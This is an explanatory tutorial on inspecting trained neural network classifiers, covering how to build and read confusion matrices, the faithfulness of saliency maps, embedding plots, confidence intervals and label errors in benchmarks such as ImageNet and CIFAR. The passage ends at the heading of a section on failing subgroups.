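# Confusion matrices, saliency maps and embedding plots: how to examine a trained neural network

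## What the three plots show and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Its rule comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers agree with a collection of labelled examples. Reading the finished weights does not reveal the reasons for those answers. To describe such a network, researchers usually start with three pictures. A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class (row), how often the network predicted each class (column). A saliency map gives each part of one input a score for its importance to one output. An embedding plot shows many inputs as dots on a plane, placed so that inputs with similar internal representations tend to lie close together.

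All three plots are post-hoc methods, which describe a network after training and leave it unchanged. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) argues that deep networks need such methods because their computations are too long to follow and their inputs, such as pixels, mean little individually. A reader can directly inspect a model that combines meaningful inputs, such as age, weight and heart rate, in one short formula.

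### One image, from pixels to predicted class

One example is the classifier in *Deep learning mediated single time-point image-based prediction of embryo developmental outcome* (Kanakasabapathy, Thirumalaraju and colleagues, 2020). The network was trained on photographs of human embryos taken 70 hours after insemination to predict how far each embryo would have developed by 113 hours. Its five classes ranged from embryos that had stopped developing (class 1) to embryos that had reached the later blastocyst stage and were of high enough quality to freeze (class 5).

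The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new set of numbers, its activations. Near the end of this network one layer produces 2,048 activations for each photograph. That list of 2,048 numbers is the image's embedding at that layer. (An embedding is always the long list, never the two-dimensional picture that someone later makes from it. The picture is a projection.)

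The last layer turns the embedding into five raw scores, one per class, which go by the name of logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits $s_1, \dots, s_5$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction. For example, if the logits are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 0.56 and the second about 0.21. If only the second logit changes, from 1 to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 0.65. A class's probability always depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own, which is one reason to distinguish logits from probabilities when describing what an output depends on.

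Held-out data are examples that played no part in fitting the network. Kanakasabapathy and colleagues, for example, trained on 1,190 of their 2,449 images, used 511 for validation (checking and tuning during development) and kept 748 for the final test. A plot made from the training images may partly reflect memorised answers, so describing how the network handles new cases requires images from outside the training set.

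A gradient measures how fast the result of a calculation changes when each number that goes into it is changed slightly, with the others held fixed. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights. With the weights fixed, the same method can work backwards from a logit to the pixels to measure how sensitive the logit is to each pixel.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on embeddings to test what can be read from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea and reported that classes became easier to separate linearly with each successive layer. Probes can also test for properties that are not part of the network's own task. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, gives the example of a probe that uses a language model's activations to predict the number of lines in a piece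 of code. A probe that succeeds on held-out data shows that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can read, but not that the network uses it.

### Which question, how many inputs, how much access

The three plots address different questions, and they also differ in how much of the network a researcher has to be able to reach.

| Plot | Question | Inputs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
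| Confusion matrix | Which classes does the network mistake for which? | Many, with true labels | Predicted classes |
| Saliency map, by occlusion | Which parts of this input does one output depend on? | One | Output scores for altered copies of the input |
| Saliency map, by gradient | Which parts of this input is one output sensitive to? | One | Weights |
| Embedding plot | Which inputs does the network represent alike? | Many | Activations of a chosen layer |

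Of the three plots, the confusion matrix needs the least access to the network. Anyone who has labelled images and a way to submit them can fill it in. It also shows differences between classes that an overall accuracy figure can hide. When judged only on whether an embryo would become a blastocyst at all, the embryo network was right for 71.87% of the test images. It was right for 85.50% of the embryos that became blastocysts, but for only 46.49% of those that did not.

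Occlusion also uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The researcher covers one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how far the class score falls, and then moves the patch. Bau points out that one map can take hundreds of runs and describes only a single image. Gradient methods need only one or a few backward passes, but they require access to the weights. An embedding plot requires the activations of some layer, which a company selling access to a model may not provide.

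So a researcher with only a web interface can still make two of the three plots. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of visualisation methods, observe that in papers about opening the "black box", the phrase refers to the internal complexity of neural networks. Although the phrase suggests a sealed container, in most of this literature the researcher has all the weights on disk but cannot interpret them.

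### Where the plots came from

Two of the three plots were first used to study something other than neural networks. The confusion matrix comes from research on hearing. Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, had five women take turns reading nonsense syllables over a distorted or noisy voice channel while the other four wrote down what they heard. The syllables used sixteen consonants, so the tally filled a 16-by-16 table, with the spoken consonant down the side and the written one across the top. Miller and Nicely called such tables "confusion matrices".

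They complained that most earlier studies had reported only the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly, which treats every mistake as equivalent. The same complaint applies to accuracy figures today. The full tables showed that, in noise, mistakes followed a pattern. In one of the noisier conditions, listeners wrote "k" for a spoken "p" 65 times and the correct "p" only 51 times, yet they almost never wrote "b". Noise badly damaged cues about where in the mouth a sound is made, but it did little damage to voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that separates "b" from "p". The errors carried information about how the listeners were telling sounds apart, and people now hope to learn the same kind of thing from a network's errors.

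The usual method for making embedding plots is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It gives each point in a large data set a position on a two- or three-dimensional map and aims to place very similar points close together. Their opening examples of such data are measurements of cell nuclei, pixel values and word counts. Principal components analysis (PCA), an older linear method that they trace to a 1933 paper, focuses on keeping dissimilar points far apart. Both methods accept any list of vectors, so researchers could apply them to embeddings without modification. By 2018 this practice was familiar enough that Hohman and colleagues used it in a made-up sentence to illustrate a typical visualisation study.

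Saliency maps for image networks appeared in 2013, a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet object-recognition contest and left people wondering how it had done so. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels and displayed its magnitude as an image. They noted that a 2010 paper had already used a similar technique with a different kind of classifier. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion the same year in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

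### A standard kit

The three plots are now routine enough to be packaged together. William Li's *exigo*, a small public code repository, downloads MNIST (images of handwritten digits), trains a network on it, and produces a confusion matrix, saliency maps and a t-SNE projection of the embeddings. Users can substitute another data set.

Its documentation shows a confusion matrix from each of the first two rounds of training, and saliency maps from before and after training. In the sample log, the loss on evaluation data after the first round is 2.198. Under the usual loss function for classifiers, a network that gave all ten digits the same probability would score about 2.303, so this one has probably learned very little, but the software still draws the plots. A picture from an untrained network is a simple control, because it shows what the same analysis produces when there is nothing to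 find. Anything that appears in both that picture and the trained network's needs some explanation other than learning.

In applied work, the three plots often serve as the explanation itself. Kanakasabapathy and colleagues present all three for their embryo classifier. The confusion matrix showed that the network mixed up classes 2, 3 and 4, and the t-SNE projection also showed poor separation between the classes. The saliency maps were less helpful. The team reports that "scattered highlights" made it hard to identify all the regions the network used, though most maps highlighted the embryo's cells and areas of fragmentation, which embryologists also examine.

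That last observation deserves some suspicion, though readers tend to find this kind convincing. It shows that the maps look sensible to an expert, but not whether the predictions would have changed if those regions had looked different. The paper describes no experiment that altered the regions to test this.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. No one can observe a reasoning process directly, so for plots a narrower definition is more useful, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network's output depends on. A researcher can test this by intervention, deliberately changing the input or the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation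 predicts.

People easily confuse the two properties because a plausible explanation makes them feel they understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think this confusion is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

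They also invent a system to show how much the two can differ. It classifies text and colours the words that supposedly mattered, but it actually colours random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking colours accompany correct answers. Yet the colours have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Researchers who measured only how well users performed would have rated the heat map highly.

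Real saliency maps can fail in a related way. Bau describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of a network's top layer, so that it could no longer classify accurately. Some gradient-based methods still produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have shown much about how the working network reached its answers.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe a stranger, opposite case in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network at least 99% confident in its prediction when they replaced all the others with an uninformative average value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs, these sets made up on average less than 5% of the image. That is about fifty pixels, and they look like nonsense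 to a person. The networks still classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels about as accurately as whole ones, and on average with slightly more confidence.

A few dozen scattered dots are a thoroughly implausible explanation, but they are faithful in the limited sense that the network's output follows from them. Carter and colleagues showed that these pixels are enough to produce the output, but not that the network ignores the rest when it has the whole photograph. Still, the dots were far from arbitrary. Random sets of the same size did much worse, and the chosen sets were specific to the network they came from. One network classified its own sets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design, trained separately, managed 25.8% on them. Anyone who rejected these maps because they looked wrong would have missed a real finding about the network.

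Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and anyone else can only report whether it matches their expectations. The same objection applies to scoring a saliency map by how well it overlaps with the object in the photograph, since the network may have been using the background.

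Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider searching for a perfectly faithful method a waste of effort. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness tests, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. The available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one model or task to the next.

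## Building and reading a confusion matrix

Each cell of a confusion matrix counts how often the network gave a particular label to test images of a particular class. The table is therefore exact for those images and involves no guess about how the network works. People misread it when they treat the counts as a forecast for other data, or look at the plot's colours and skip the numbers.

### From held-out data to a finished plot

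The researcher first chooses images that were held out of training, and these have to be kept out of later repairs too. If the researcher uses the matrix to repair the network and then builds a new one from the same images, the new matrix partly measures how well the repairs fit those images. Related examples should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends this for all of one person's texts if the classifier will later be used on texts from new people, because it can learn the habits of individuals. The same reasoning applies to several photographs of one patient.

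Next comes the decision rule, which turns the network's probabilities into a single predicted class. The usual rule takes the class with the highest probability. With two classes, a researcher may instead set a threshold and predict "positive" whenever the probability of that class exceeds it. Either way, the choice should come before anyone sees the test results. (A language model that answers in free text needs a further rule for turning its answers into classes.)

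Then the counting starts. True classes go in the rows and predicted classes in the columns, but some software swaps them, so the axes need labels. Here is an invented example with 210 images in three classes:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 90% |
| B | 20 | 75 | 5 | 100 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
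| Total | 110 | 87 | 13 | 210 | |
| Precision | 82% | 86% | 46% | | |

After counting, the researcher can normalise the table by dividing each cell by its row or column total, and then display it, usually as a grid with darker or brighter colours for larger values.

### Rows, columns and summary numbers

Dividing each count by its row total shows how the network classified the images of each true class. It classified 20% of the Bs as As but only 8% of the As as Bs, so the confusion is mostly in one direction. Dividing by the column total instead shows how reliable each prediction is. When this network predicted A, the image was a B in 20 of 110 cases, or 18%.

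As Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neo*, each kind of normalisation puts a familiar metric on the diagonal. Dividing by rows gives recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognised. Dividing by columns gives precision, the share of its predictions of a class that were correct. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of images of true class $i$ that the network assigned to class $j$, then for class $c$

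$$\text{recall}_c = \frac{n_{cc}}{\sum_j n_{cj}}, \qquad \text{precision}_c = \frac{n_{cc}}{\sum_i n_{ic}}.$$

For class C, recall is 6 out of 10 and precision is 6 out of 13, or 46%.

A class's precision and recall can differ widely. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), lecture notes written with AI assistance, describes a small network trained on photographs of cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks, with 400 training images for each class except trucks, which have 90. Its accuracy on 600 test images is 50.3%, about twice what guessing would achieve. But it correctly classifies only 13 of the 150 trucks, a recall of 9%, and misclassifies 103 as automobiles. Precision for trucks is 72%, the highest of the four classes, because the network seldom predicts "truck".

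Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of images. In the invented example, it is 171 out of 210, or 81.4%. Large classes dominate that figure. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the recalls, so each class counts equally. It is 75% in the invented example. On the embryo network's two-way task, balanced accuracy is about 66%, roughly six points below accuracy.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a more extreme example in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, with 100 positives among 10,000 cases. A rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 99.0%. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has an accuracy of only 94.9%, because it also raises 495 false alarms. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put the useless rule first, whereas its balanced accuracy is 50.0%, compared with 87.5% for the model.

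F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a network cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. For class C, F1 is 52%. With several classes, the overall F1 also depends on the choice of average. Macro F1 averages the classes' F1 scores equally and is 73% here. Micro F1 pools all the decisions first, and when every image has exactly one label it equals accuracy, which is 81% here. Baygin and colleagues get 0.890 and 0.707 from a single three-class matrix by using the two averages, so an F1 score for several classes means little unless the author states which average it is.

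### When a class becomes more common

If class C becomes ten times as common and the network treats each C exactly as before, the bottom row changes from 0, 4, 6 to 0, 40, 60. The recall of C is still 60%. Its precision rises from 46% to about 90%, because the number of correct C predictions grows from 6 to 60 while the number of As and Bs wrongly called C stays at seven. The precision of B falls from 86% to 61%, because the network now mistakes 40 Cs for Bs instead of 4. Accuracy drops to 75%.

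Precision drops most severely for rare classes. Baygin and colleagues take a classifier that recognises 80% of positives and 90% of negatives. Its precision is 0.889 when half of all cases are positive, but 0.008 when one in a thousand is. At the lower rate, 10,000 cases include 10 positives, and the classifier finds 8 of them but wrongly labels 999 negatives as positive.

The remedy is to normalise the rows and then weight them by the class mix expected in use. If $r_{kc}$ is the share of class $k$ that the network assigns to class $c$, and $\pi_k$ is the expected share of class $k$ among future images, then

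$$\text{precision}_c = \frac{\pi_c \, r_{cc}}{\sum_k \pi_k \, r_{kc}}.$$

This calculation assumes that the rates within each row stay fixed, which may not be true. A clinic that sees more cases of a disease may also see it earlier, when it is harder to recognise. Reweighting the old matrix cannot correct for that, because the images themselves have changed as well as the proportion in each class. The researcher would have to collect and label some of the new images.

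### How much a small cell can show

The recall of C rests on ten images. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate behind an observed proportion $\hat{p}$ from $n$ cases:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence ($z = 1.96$), the interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%, so ten images are too few to tell reliably whether the network misses most Cs or catches most of them. For A, where the network recognised 90 of 100 images, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

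The empty cell in the bottom row is also uncertain. The network took none of the ten Cs for an A, but the interval for 0 out of 10 reaches 28%. The simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, would run from zero to zero and imply certainty. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and high true rates, 95% Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. The Wilson method performed much better, as did the Agresti–Coull method, which is roughly the Wald formula applied after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

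The $n$ in these formulas is the metric's denominator, which is the number of images in the class for recall and the number of times the network predicted the class for precision. Birchfield's 72% precision for trucks comes from 18 predictions, and its Wilson interval runs from about 49% to 87%. That range includes the precision for dogs (52%) and automobiles (51%), so the higher precision for trucks may be partly luck.

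Anglin also calculates how many cases are needed for a given degree of certainty. If the true recall is about 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way takes 78 images of the class, and estimating it to within 5 points takes 320. With the class mix of the invented example, getting 78 Cs would mean labelling around 1,640 images. Seeking out extra Cs takes less labelling, and the recall estimate stays valid if those Cs are typical. Precision then has to be calculated with the weighted formula above, because the test set no longer has the natural class mix.

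F1 has no simple confidence interval because it combines two proportions. Researchers can estimate one with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples with replacement from the test results and records how much the score varies. Anglin finds that adding one imaginary case to each of the four cells of a two-class matrix before resampling makes the intervals considerably more reliable in small samples.

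All these formulas treat test cases as independent. If each person contributes $B$ examples, and results within a person have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + \rho(B-1)$. With 30 examples per person and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 3.9, so the interval should be nearly twice as wide.

Most readers never see such intervals. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models as classifiers, Anglin found that fewer than half reported any uncertainty for their metrics. The way people read confusion matrices adds another problem. A table with ten classes has 90 cells for errors, and readers look first at the largest. Chance probably accounts for some of that cell's size, since a cell is more likely to rank first when chance has inflated its count. The simplest safeguard is to check the cell on a second batch of held-out images.

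### Errors that the colours hide

When a confusion matrix is coloured by count, a good classifier's diagonal is so bright that the other cells look blank. Improving the network moves more images onto the diagonal and makes the remaining errors even harder to see. In Neo, an interactive tool that Görtler and colleagues built at Apple, users can remove the diagonal so that the whole colour range applies to the errors. Neo also marks cells with a count of zero with a small grey dash, to distinguish them from cells with low counts. *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) instead fills the diagonal with class names and offers a logarithmic colour scale. This scale makes small values easier to see, but it can also make a few chance errors look like a pattern.

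Classes of unequal size cause a similar problem, and hiding the diagonal does not solve it. In the invented example, the network took 4 of the 10 Cs for Bs. This 40% error rate is the highest in the table, yet the cell would look paler than the one for the 8 As that the network took for Bs. Row normalisation fixes this. Görtler and colleagues show the effect on a network that recognises buttons, icons and other elements in screenshots of mobile apps. Its test data contained about 42,000 pieces of text and 18,000 icons, and these two classes dominated the colours. Normalisation revealed that the network often confused ticked checkboxes with icons.

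Normalisation, however, hides the number of examples in each row, so 4 out of 10 gets the same colour as 400 out of 1,000. The best compromise is to colour the cells by row percentage and print the counts in them, or at least print each row's total beside it.

### Confidence and thresholds

Every prediction adds one to the matrix, whether the network gave its chosen class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the matrix doesn't show whether those probabilities are reliable. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate this by stretching and shrinking one set of 5,000 logits. The three resulting versions make identical decisions, with an accuracy of 0.769, and so would produce the same confusion matrix. Only one is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability turn out positive. Its probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.106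 for the version whose probabilities are too close to 0.5 and 0.094 for the version whose probabilities are too extreme.

A reliability diagram, which plots predicted probability against observed frequency, restores some of this information. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, includes both reliability diagrams and a confusion matrix. A second grid showing the mean confidence in each cell would help separate near-ties from confident errors.

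*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) fills the matrix with uncertainty instead of counts. Each cell estimates the uncertainty between two classes that comes from the model's limited knowledge. In a medical grading task, uncertainty between "safe" and "critical" grades averaged 2.7 times the uncertainty among safe grades. A count of errors might not show this difference, which would matter to a doctor. The measure is symmetrical, so the ordinary matrix is still needed to show which of the two grades the model tends to choose wrongly.

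A confusion matrix also doesn't show the threshold used to produce it. Baygin and colleagues apply five threshold rules to the same scores. At the default of 0.5, the classifier finds 82% of positives with a precision of 60%. At 0.28 it finds 95%, but precision drops to 35%. If a missed positive counts twenty times as much as a false alarm, the lower threshold reduces the weighted total of errors by about a third. Each rule gives a different matrix, so a single matrix reflects both the network and the choice of threshold. The caption should state the rule and the data used to choose it. If the threshold is still undecided, two or three matrices at different thresholds are more useful than one.

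The numbers from Baygin and colleagues all come from constructed data. They prove that these effects exist and can be large but, as the paper says, they don't measure how often the effects distort published results.

### Hundreds of classes

The confusion matrix for a network with 1,000 classes has a million cells. The standard ImageNet validation set contains 50,000 images, so at least 95% of those cells must be empty, and drawing the whole matrix is rarely worthwhile.

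The mildest remedy is to reorder the classes, since alphabetical order scatters related ones. Putting frequently confused classes side by side gathers the errors into blocks along the diagonal, and a researcher can do this by hand or with a clustering algorithm. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, treat the errors as a network and use software to find the groups. Such algorithms can find faint blocks even in noise, so a sensible control is to shuffle the errors within each row and run the same procedure again.

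Another option is to show only some classes, but the rule for picking them matters. Hinterreiter and colleagues tried two rules on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ten classes with the lowest F1 scores included furry animals, such as bears and otters, along with boys, girls and babies. The animals' errors were spread over many classes, while boys, girls and babies were mostly confused with one another. The ten largest error cells instead involved several kinds of trees and flowers.

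Collapsing related classes into one keeps every image in the matrix. Merging A and B in the invented example means adding up the four cells they share (90, 8, 20 and 75). The merged class has a recall of 96.5%, and overall accuracy rises from 81.4% to 94.8%, because all 28 confusions between A and B are now on the diagonal and count as correct. Hinterreiter and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 that could barely tell one kind of tree from another, but merging the classes into the dataset's 20 broader groups hid this. Trees were the only group whose test results did not fall behind its training results, so the network seemed to avoid overfitting on them. Anyone who collapses a matrix should therefore be able to expand the merged classes again.

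Neo makes this easy by arranging classes in a hierarchy that users can fold, unfold or enter, and by recalculating the metrics at each level. With an ImageNet network, Görtler and colleagues opened the group of natural landscapes and found that most classes had an accuracy above 91%, but the "shore" group had 88%. The network confused the group's two members, lakeside and seaside, with each other, as one might expect, but also with sandbars and promontories, which belong to a different branch. A fixed grouping would have separated those errors from each other.

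Neo also handles images with several labels at once, such as a fruit's type and its taste. Three types and three tastes give 81 combinations of true and predicted labels. Neo treats the counts as a joint probability distribution, which users can reduce to a flat table by summing over a label they do not need, keeping only cases with a particular value, or nesting one label inside another. Görtler and colleagues used this to examine a simple classifier for abusive comments. The classifier found about 2,000 of roughly 5,000 mildly toxic comments, and did better on those that also contained identity hate.

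In a survey of 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple, 9 said they worked with hierarchical labels and 11 with multiple labels, so ordinary confusion matrices are poorly suited to much real work. The sample is small and comes from one company. Neo works poorly with more than about 100 classes that have no hierarchy. *MLMC* (2025), a visual tool for comparing classifiers that assign several labels, does not use a confusion matrix.

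### Comparing matrices across training

A confusion matrix normally describes a network at one moment, but the pattern of errors can change as training continues. The ConfusionFlow tool keeps the usual layout but replaces the number in each cell with a small strip or line chart showing how that error changed with each pass through the training data. Each cell can show several networks or test sets in different colours. An extra column shows how many images of each class the network missed, and an extra row shows its false alarms for each class. The tool needs only the true and predicted labels from each pass, so it works with any classifier.

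Hinterreiter and colleagues used it to compare the original CIFAR-10 test images with a newer set collected for the same ten classes. Overall accuracy was lower on the new images. Most error cells were similar for both sets, but confusion between automobiles and trucks was about twice as frequent on the new one. It remained higher throughout training, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of the final pass. This suggests that the two sets of images differ, although the matrix cannot show how.

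The ConfusionFlow paper also tracks networks that sort pictures of clothing. One lost most of its accuracy after ten passes. Another, with less than 4% of the original connections, kept learning and performed better overall. However, it confused shirts, T-shirts and pullovers more often than the failing network did, which comparing accuracy alone would not have shown. ConfusionFlow's main limit is space. It works well up to about 15 classes and becomes cramped at 20.

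Even a full history of training covers only one run. *ShiftGuard*'s matrix for CIFAR-10 has 67 dogs in the cat column and 66 cats in the dog column, out of 1,000 images of each animal. The Wilson interval for the dogs, about 5% to 8%, allows for a different draw of test images but not for a different training run. *ShiftGuard* states that all its figures come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. To find out whether an error comes from the method or from one network, a researcher has to train several networks with different seeds and compare the same cell in their matrices.

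## Finding out why two classes are confused

Once an off-diagonal cell has stayed large on a second batch of images and in a few retrained networks, a researcher can look for the cause, and four causes are common. The labels may be wrong, so that some correct predictions count as errors. The two classes may overlap, so that some images fit both. The network may fail on one subtype of a class while handling the rest well. Or it may rely on a misleading feature, such as a background that usually appears with one of the classes. Any of these can produce the same number in the same cell, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from the matrix alone.

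### Looking at the images

The first step is to look at the images in the cell. A reviewer who knows they are all errors will expect to find something wrong with them, so it helps to mix in correctly classified images of both classes and hide the labels and predictions. The correctly classified images also serve as a comparison. For example, the fact that 60% of the misclassified dogs are standing on snow is only interesting if the percentage is lower among the correctly classified dogs.

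Looking suggests a cause, and each cause has its own check:

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Several people label the images without seeing the given label | They agree with each other and reject the given label |
| Overlapping classes | The same people label some images twice | They disagree, accept both classes or change their answers |
| Failing subgroup | A person marks the subtype in every test image of the class | Recall is much lower for the subtype than for the rest |
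| Misleading feature | The researcher alters the feature and leaves the rest of the image alone | The prediction changes, and other edits of similar size do not change it |

Relabelling comes first because it shows which images have a label that people agree with. On those images the network is wrong, and the last two checks are worth doing only for them. The errors in a single cell of the confusion matrix often have several causes, so it is better to report how many images fall under each cause than to pick one explanation for all of them.

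### Wrong labels

Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a network to pick out suspicious ones. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that produces another matrix, with given labels as rows and estimated true labels as columns. The method needs class probabilities for each image from a network that was not trained on that image. Researchers can get these through cross-validation, by splitting the data into, say, four parts and predicting each part with a network trained on the other three.

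The method then sets a threshold for each class. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability of class $j$ for image $x$, and $n_j$ images carry the label $j$, the threshold is the average probability of $j$ among those images:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x)$$

An image $x$ labelled $i$ adds one to the cell $C_{ij}$ if $p_j(x) \ge t_j$. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method counts the image only under the most probable one. If none does, the method leaves the image out.

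Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. If the network gives an image labelled "fox" a 0.9 probability of being a dog, the image is counted in the cell for dogs labelled as foxes. If the probabilities are 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox, neither reaches its threshold and the image is not counted, whereas an ordinary confusion matrix would count it as a predicted dog. The thresholds compensate for overconfidence about one class, which would otherwise add images from every row to that class's column.

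Finally, the method scales each row up to the number of images with that label. If 100 images carry the label "fox", and 60 of them count as foxes and 15 as dogs, the estimate is 80 foxes and 20 dogs. With $n$ images in total, the estimated share of all images that have the label $i$ but belong to class $j$ is

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n} \cdot \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. That is doubtful, since people are probably more likely to mislabel a blurred or unusual picture. The network, rather than the label, may also be wrong about an unusual picture, so a flagged image is only a candidate for human review.

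In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. For most of these datasets, each flagged example was then checked by five crowd workers, who chose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label.

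| Image set | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

Across the ten datasets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about half of the examples that confident learning flagged were mislabelled. One false alarm was a photograph of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane, correctly labelled as an aeroplane. This is an unusual subtype of the class, so confident learning can flag correct labels as errors when the model fails on a subgroup.

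The percentages are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. In a smaller review of ImageNet, experts also checked unflagged images and found a problem with 16.0% of them, compared with 41.4% of the flagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues estimated from this that nearly 20% of the validation set has label errors. But in more than half of the problems among the unflagged images, both the given label and the suggested one applied. Without such cases, the experts' figures give an error rate of about 9%.

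Later relabelling gave a similar result. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, marking every object that a person would notice straight away. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), had put the share showing none of the classes at about 5%. The new labels aren't final either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared them with an older relabelling, and the two agreed for 86% of images on whether the original label was right.

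Wrong labels are especially common among the images that networks consistently get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them misclassified. Of those with a clear verdict in the new annotations, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which every classifier named a class that was not present.

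Correcting only the labels in an error cell biases the result, because those corrections can only raise the network's score. The diagonal also contains wrong labels, which the network may have learned to reproduce. The 2021 audit offers some evidence of this. On 1,428 ImageNet images with corrected labels, NASNet matched the original labels best of 34 networks but ranked 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. The ranking on the full test set hardly changed, and the comparison may be slightly unfair because a ResNet-50 had proposed every corrected label. Still, the relabellers should receive a random sample from the diagonal along with the errors.

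### Classes that overlap

Some classes overlap, so the choice between their labels is arbitrary. For example, confident learning flagged an estimated 645 ImageNet images labeled "projectile" as mislabeled missiles, but a missile is a projectile. Relabeling them would be just as arbitrary, so the remedy is to merge the two classes or accept both answers.

Fröhlich and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and it often confused the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby. To test whether these classes overlap, they asked 31 people aged 21 to 66 to label validation images from them in five questionnaires of 100 questions each. About a third of the images were repeats.

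People made fewer errors than the network but in a similar pattern, mixing up boys, girls and babies most. When participants saw an image again, they gave the same answer only 83% of the time, although they attributed at most two answers in 100 to accidental slips. For one picture of a girl, 39% chose the correct label the first time and 23% the second. More training cannot teach a network to recover a label that the picture does not determine.

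Overlap did not explain everything. The network mistook women for girls and girls for women. People also mistook girls for women, but far fewer mistook women for girls. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that many of the women in CIFAR-100 are wearing bikinis, so the network may have learned to treat fully clothed women as girls. They did not test this, but the comparison with people shows where to look, because errors that only the network makes need an explanation from inside the network.

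### Subgroups that fail unnoticed

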